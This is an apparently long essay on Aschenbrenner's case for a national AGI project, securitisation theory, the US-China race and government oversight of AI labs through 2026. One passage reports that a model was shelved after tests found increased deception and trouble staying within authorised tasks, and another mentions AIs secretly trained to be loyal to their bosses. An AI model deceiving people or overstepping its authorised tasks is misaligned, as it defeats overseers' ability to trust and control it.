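In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined a merger of the Western labs, which Aschenbrenner treats as nearly inevitable. They guessed that it would do more harm than good, but stressed that they were very uncertain.

Pooling computing power should make American development faster, and a larger lead would leave more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own companies, and a single American project would probably be more bureaucratic. Hadshar and Davidson also warned that if the government creates the project to beat China, its leaders may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner, because he wants the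 lead mainly so that someone can use it to slow down.

They also found the effect on security unclear. Thieves would have fewer targets and face better defences, but would have a stronger reason to attack.

Hadshar and Davidson worried most about the power a single project would have. Rival companies have the expertise to notice when one of them trains an AI to be secretly loyal to its bosses, but nobody outside a single project would have that expertise. Aschenbrenner relies on constitutional checks to prevent abuse. Hadshar and Davidson replied that such a powerful project might ignore those checks, whereas competing companies have to keep selling their products to survive. They preferred that the government provide or require strong security at several companies. They added that Aschenbrenner could be right about Boeing but wrong about the single project, because defence contracting doesn't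 require companies to merge.

Their conclusion depends partly on putting the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which makes a coup look relatively more important. Bensinger would reject both options, since he doesn't think the number of companies matters much if any of them can destroy the world.

### The lead and alignment in 2026

The healthy lead hasn't appeared, at least among models that the public can use. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead and thought that two months would leave no margin. At the rate METR measured, models' time horizons less than double in three months and grow about a hundredfold in two years.

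Raschka compared released models, and companies in both countries may have better unreleased ones, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. His figure also can't show whether Chinese developers caught up through theft or through their own work. Aschenbrenner worried that rogue states would steal American weights, but the position is now worse in one respect, because they can download a model only a few months behind the best without stealing anything.

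A narrow gap between the United States and China hurts Aschenbrenner's plan more than Bensinger's, because Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to make time for safety work. But a treaty still wouldn't be easy, because Aschenbrenner's argument that a country could break the agreement and race ahead applies most strongly when the race is already close.

The evidence on alignment is harder to interpret. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", Reuters, September 2026). Aschenbrenner could take some comfort from this, since the tests found a problem, the company held the model back, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

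Bensinger could answer that two more years of work had produced a more capable but less trustworthy model, and that OpenAI found this out only after building it. Holding back a release protects customers, but it wouldn't help against a system that was dangerous inside the lab. Neither side can claim much from this one case, because they disagree about systems too capable for people to test and understand, and people could still test GPT-6.1 Astra and understand what it had done wrong.

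Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved somewhat closer to Bensinger's view of the balance between danger and preparation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He still thinks careful developers can reduce the risks, which Bensinger denies.

### The government in 2026

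Nothing publicly known by December 2026 amounts to the Project. The leading labs remain separate companies, and there is no public sign that their researchers have moved to a secure site or that Congress is paying for a giant cluster. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) was still urging the government to take them over. A secret programme is possible, but one on the scale Aschenbrenner described would be hard to hide. His deadline hasn't passed, since he expected the Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

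*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard from May 2026, found that his political forecasts had mostly not come true or had been reversed, while his forecasts about computing and energy were more convincing. The government became much more active in June, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order created the basic structure for proper oversight but failed to make it mandatory.

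On 12 June, a week after she wrote, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement and the administration had not published the framework.

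This gives the government real power over the companies, but only to stop a product. In Aschenbrenner's Project the government would also direct the research, guard the weights and decide when to slow down. The episode is also hard to reconcile with his argument about a lawful chain of command, which depends on courts and legislators restraining whoever is in charge. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticised the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The public isn't allowed to read the rules, which makes them hard for companies to challenge.

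The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, looks even less like the Project. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding. Aschenbrenner did predict that companies would "voluntarily"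 do what Washington wanted, but he expected that to be a merger.

Even less of what Bensinger wanted has happened. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models supports his claim that governments can say no to AI companies, but it lasted only 19 days and applied to one company in one country.

The legislation Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) falls between the two plans. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. He would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

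A single 90-day wait would use up roughly the whole lead Raschka measured. If American companies had to wait before each large advance and Chinese companies didn't, the United States would soon need either a bigger lead or China's agreement.

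## Readers who thought the essays would help cause a race

Some Forum readers thought Aschenbrenner was spreading the belief that the US and China were already in a race. If both governments believed this, an agreement between them would be harder to reach. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the linkpost thread that "Maps pull the territory," and didn't accept Aschenbrenner's defence that he was only being realistic. Another reader explained the idea with the example of a town that exists only on a map but becomes real if shopkeepers and customers both go there expecting to find it.

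A member called jacobjacob made the charge at greater length in the comments on *Against Aschenbrenner*, which Futerman published under the name Deogin. They agreed with much of the forecast and used something like it for their own planning, but they objected to how Aschenbrenner sold it. They thought he wrote as one of a tiny circle of very smart people who could see what was coming, hinted that readers who believed him could still get rich, and presented the geopolitical outcome as inevitable. The launch-day burst of praise on social media also looked coordinated to them. They felt that he was trying to make a story come true rather than find out whether it was accurate.

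Joseph Miller replied that nearly everything on jacobjacob's list was an empirical claim, and that anyone who thought the claims false should explain why. On LessWrong, a related discussion site, jacobjacob answered with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks the owner of a financial exchange why the exchange works so closely with his trading desk. The owner replies that his engineers are brilliant and that anyone who joins will become a millionaire, which may both be true but don't answer the question.

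Miller's rule works for most of the list but less well for "inevitable", because an essay about what governments will do can change what they do. Similarly, a respected banker who predicts a run on a bank may cause one. Readers of such a forecast need to consider its effects as well as its accuracy.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Futerman based his case on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. In their account, an issue becomes a security issue only when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something, usually the state, and the relevant audience accepts the claim. Measures that are normally out of the question, such as war or detention without trial, then become acceptable.

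Futerman's example is a country whose coal plant kills ten people a year across the border through air pollution. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the same country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility. (The example is a little loose, since a missile also reveals an intention to kill.)

When the thing in danger is larger than a state, the theorists speak of macrosecuritisation. The late Nathan Sears studied attempts at it in a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. He looked at ten cases:

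- international control of atomic energy
- the spread of nuclear weapons
- the prohibition of nuclear weapons
- nuclear winter
- biological weapons
- the ozone hole
- global warming
- the climate emergency
- the loss of biodiversity
- artificial intelligence

Futerman reports at least partial success in four of these: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. In the other cases, the great powers never agreed that humanity faced a danger that took priority over their other concerns. Sears found that in each major failure, leaders had put their nation's survival ahead of humanity's. A government that fears for its own nation tries to get ahead of the others, when protecting humanity would require them all to hold back together.

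One LessWrong reader objected to Futerman's statement that the national framing is "definitionally" dangerous. Sears defines macrosecuritisation failure as a failure to do enough about the threat, so such a failure is dangerous by definition. But only evidence can show that the national framing causes it. Futerman admitted that he had worded the statement badly and said the evidence was in Sears's case studies, three of which are detailed.

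Ten cases can't settle the matter, partly because the great powers may have cooperated where they had to give up little. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the non-proliferation treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. Biological weapons look like Futerman's best example, since states agreed to give up a whole class of arms, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a large secret programme. Leaders may also have used the language of national security because the military stakes were already high, which would make the language partly a result of the rivalry.

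### The charge against Aschenbrenner

Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three described a race with China. Word counts are a crude measure, and Aschenbrenner spends a whole essay on alignment, which concerns everyone. But he also states his priorities explicitly in the three principles of what he calls "AGI realism". Two are about American security and American leadership, and the other is a warning not to "screw it up".

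Futerman argued that a 23-year-old with an investment firm might matter because expert communities have often influenced how governments see a threat. Scientists had some success in this way with the ozone hole and nuclear winter. Atomic scientists also pushed for international control in the 1940s, but supporters of a national approach outmanoeuvred them.

Futerman thought people in AI safety were better placed in 2024. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, and Paul Christiano worked at the government's AI Safety Institute. Futerman also thought that a moratorium on AGI would disrupt far fewer lives than climate policy does, and that AI companies would struggle to deny a risk they had already acknowledged in public. He therefore expected Aschenbrenner's influence to depend largely on whether the AI safety community backed him.

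This argument is a particular problem for the plan to use a healthy lead to slow down. Supporters of the Project would have to persuade officials that national survival depends on staying ahead, and later persuade the same officials that it is safe to slow down. Futerman points out that the United States kept building the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and that during the Cold War it worried about a "missile gap" when it was ahead. Hadshar and Davidson had a similar fear about a single Western project.

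Futerman wasn't even sure that better security at AI labs would help. If China can steal whatever American companies build, the United States gains less by racing, so a pause becomes more attractive. But poor security encourages a pause only if American officials see this. If they race anyway, both countries could end up with a dangerous model.

### The price of AGI and the risk of a first strike

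Futerman also accused Aschenbrenner of arguing in a circle. Aschenbrenner says the security contest prevents the United States from pausing, but part of his case for entering the contest is that pausing isn't an option.

He thought Aschenbrenner's own cost estimates made a moratorium look easier. If AGI needs a trillion-dollar cluster, very few organisations can build it. If the price is ten or a hundred times higher, only a government could pay, and only by putting AGI ahead of almost everything else. Without alarm about national security, states might be happy to forgo such a large and dangerous expense. This argument has weakened since 2024, because private companies have continued to pay for frontier models and, by Kaplan's account, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with far less computation than Aschenbrenner's forecasts suggested.

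The argument about war starts from Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could be decisive even against a nuclear-armed state. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that the other can strike back, so a country that expected to lose this ability might attack while it still could. The United States would be safe from such an attack only if it could defeat China's deterrent before China realised the United States was close. That is unlikely, because the Project would need enormous data centres and power plants, which are hard to hide.

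Aschenbrenner faces a dilemma. If China understands what superintelligence can do, it has a reason to strike first, and if it doesn't, the United States has much less reason to hurry. Futerman adds that war seems to be the default result in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI development.

All of this assumes that superintelligence could defeat deterrence, or at least that Chinese leaders would think so. jacobjacob doubted that very small drones, one of Aschenbrenner's examples, could do much, because their batteries would be too small. But if superintelligence couldn't defeat deterrence, there would also be much less reason to want to win the race.

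Futerman thought the danger of war might make cooperation easier. If neither country can win without provoking an attack, both may prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. He compared this with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The plan failed partly because the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union wouldn't give up building one until the Americans gave up theirs, but nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up. Each side could watch the other for secret projects, with an implicit threat of force behind the agreement.

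This is probably his most persuasive case for a treaty, but it fits badly with the rest of his post. He says elsewhere that national securitisation can't be the basis for safety through collaboration. Yet these governments would cooperate because each feared the other's military power, and the deal could hold even if neither thought much about humanity as a whole.

### Stories or incentives

Stephen Clare replied that Futerman had treated the problem as a choice between two narratives and left out incentives. Aschenbrenner focuses on the nation because he argues that a treaty would be unstable, since a country could gain so much by breaking out of it, and that an American lead is more likely to preserve free expression and political experiment. Clare said both claims were empirical, so Futerman needed to show they were wrong. He also thought Futerman had misread Aschenbrenner's motives. Aschenbrenner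 says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he denies that he fears dictators only because "our values are better".

At the end of July, Futerman admitted he had missed the paragraph on treaties. He still thought Aschenbrenner needed a much better argument for dismissing them, because the conclusion depends on a particular theory of how states behave. If states mainly want to be safe, as defensive realists think, they may be content with a stable balance. He also said Aschenbrenner's motives made little difference, since a race for all humanity would be as dangerous as one for the nation. He doubted that the American security establishment had a good record of protecting pluralism.

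He then conceded that his argument wouldn't convince anyone who firmly believed that cooperation is very difficult, alignment is fairly easy, and an American lead is the best route to a free future. This is a large concession, because Aschenbrenner holds roughly those views.

Clare agreed that securitisation often raises risks, but he wanted it compared with the alternative, which nobody in the thread did. He argued that cooperation could also end badly if it proved unstable, for example by spreading the technology or entrenching authoritarian governments.

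Charlie Harrison, another commenter, suggested that military and economic incentives might matter at least as much as rhetoric. The two are hard to separate here, because a government's incentive to break a treaty depends on how valuable it thinks superintelligence is, and in 2024 superintelligence didn't exist. Persuasive writing probably influences that judgment more than it would a judgment about a weapon that generals can test.

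One LessWrong reader was starting to agree with Aschenbrenner because they thought security officials might be among the few people who could get Republicans to take AI safety seriously. Donald Trump had chosen JD Vance as his running mate in July 2024, and Vance seemed to the reader to regard AI safety as a "woke" cause. Futerman replied that Republicans care about other things too, and that ordinary regulation was still safer than Aschenbrenner's approach even if a pause was unlikely.

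Some readers said the essays or Futerman's post had changed their minds. Phib wrote that the essays had moved them strongly towards national security as the most promising path, and that Futerman's post had left them "a little chastened". OscarD said the post had moved them somewhat towards seeing securitisation as risky. Seth Herd agreed with Futerman that Aschenbrenner had overstated his case, but still thought Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about the best course. Forum readers enjoy long arguments about AI, so their reactions are a poor guide to how officials respond.

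### What reached Washington

The best candidate for a real effect of the essays is the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its leading recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the necessary supplies a national priority rating. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. It covers events up to 11 October, four months after Aschenbrenner published his essays.

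Larks (2024) posted the news on the Forum the same day, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The member sapphire had "spent all day crying" about it and thought the movement had contributed, because many important people had read Aschenbrenner, although the background work was older. Another member, akash, also thought the essays had probably been influential, but asked why the whole movement should take the blame. Habryka answered that a fair part of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the community, including Holden Karnofsky's mentoring. Someone else described Kulveit's comment about maps as "prescient".

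Karthik Tadepalli asked whether export controls, which many people in AI policy supported, were very different from an arms race. He argued that the controls are a declaration of hostility, and that once two economies separate, each has less to lose from a race. Habryka had also thought at the time that the work on export controls would make a race worse. If Tadepalli and Habryka are right, a policy that the movement celebrated may have done more harm than the essays.

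The commission's account gives Aschenbrenner no role. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues, warning them that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was and that they shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. In November he had said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). He doesn't mention the essays in either article, and neither does the recommendation. The recommendation also defines AGI much more strictly than Aschenbrenner does, as a system that would beat the best human minds at every task.

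The commission held a hearing on the subject, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), on 1 February, four months before Aschenbrenner's essays came out. Its chapter on the subject, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues that a country with a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor". People who already thought this way didn't need Aschenbrenner to suggest a race for AGI, though he may have made it sound more urgent.

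There is better evidence that people in Washington read him. Fortune (2025) reported that policymakers and national security officials had passed the essays around and that Ivanka Trump had praised them on social media. David Mathers, in the Larks thread, thought her post might matter more than the commission's report, because her father cares so much about personal loyalty. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a national project for years before the essays brought the idea into the mainstream. An AI governance expert similarly told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken common wisdom from inside the leading labs and packaged it well.

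Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune that he had expected some general or security official to read the essays and demand action. He worried that people in Washington who wanted to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use the essays, even if Aschenbrenner didn't share that aim.

None of these sources identifies a decision an official made because of the essays. Futerman himself, citing Sears, says governments had a history of treating AI as a route to national supremacy. That would make officials receptive to Aschenbrenner, but it would also make it harder to credit him with changing their minds. The essays probably gave people who already wanted to beat China a more detailed argument and an estimated date for AGI.

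The strongest version of the self-fulfilling prophecy has not come true so far. By December 2026 there was no public sign of the Project, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts the voluntary merger of the labs among his failed predictions. The essays may still have made officials more likely to see AI as a contest, but that would be very hard to measure.

### Whether China was racing

Aschenbrenner can't have helped cause a race that was already under way. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

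A Forum member who went through the commission's full report of nearly 800 pages found only a few references to AGI, all connected with the recommendation to build it. The report offered no evidence for Helberg's claim. Under its 2017 AI plan, China did aim to lead the world by 2030, but the plan's target of a trillion yuan for the size of the industry suggested ordinary industrial ambition.

A critic replied that a 2017 plan was useless for judging what Chinese leaders privately thought in late 2024, after everyone had changed their minds about AI. This is fair, but it isn't evidence that China was racing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had every reason to publish any proof it had of a Chinese race, although it received classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex. The critic thought that most people who followed the question believed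 China hadn't been racing, and that its leaders might be deciding whether to start, partly based on how hostile the United States seemed.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model much closer to the American ones than many people had expected. R1 was good evidence of what Chinese developers could do, but much weaker evidence of what their government wanted. In May, Kuiken said of China's AI, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should always assume this (The Washington Times, 2025). No evidence could count against this assumption, because a weak Chinese model would only mean that the good one was hidden. A commenter in the Larks thread had already compared the commission's claims with the missile gap, when American politicians also overestimated what a rival had.

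By December 2026 Chinese companies were competing at the frontier. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models. This doesn't show that the Chinese state has a crash programme to build superintelligence. Anyone, including the US government, can download Kimi's weights, and a state that believed its survival depended on winning would have good reason to keep its best model secret. The Chinese state may have a better model that it hasn't revealed, but there is no public evidence of one.

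If Beijing starts such a programme, it will be hard to trace the decision to Aschenbrenner. Chinese leaders had already faced two years of American chip controls when the commission called for a race. Either the controls or that call would give them a more obvious reason to worry than an essay by a former OpenAI employee.
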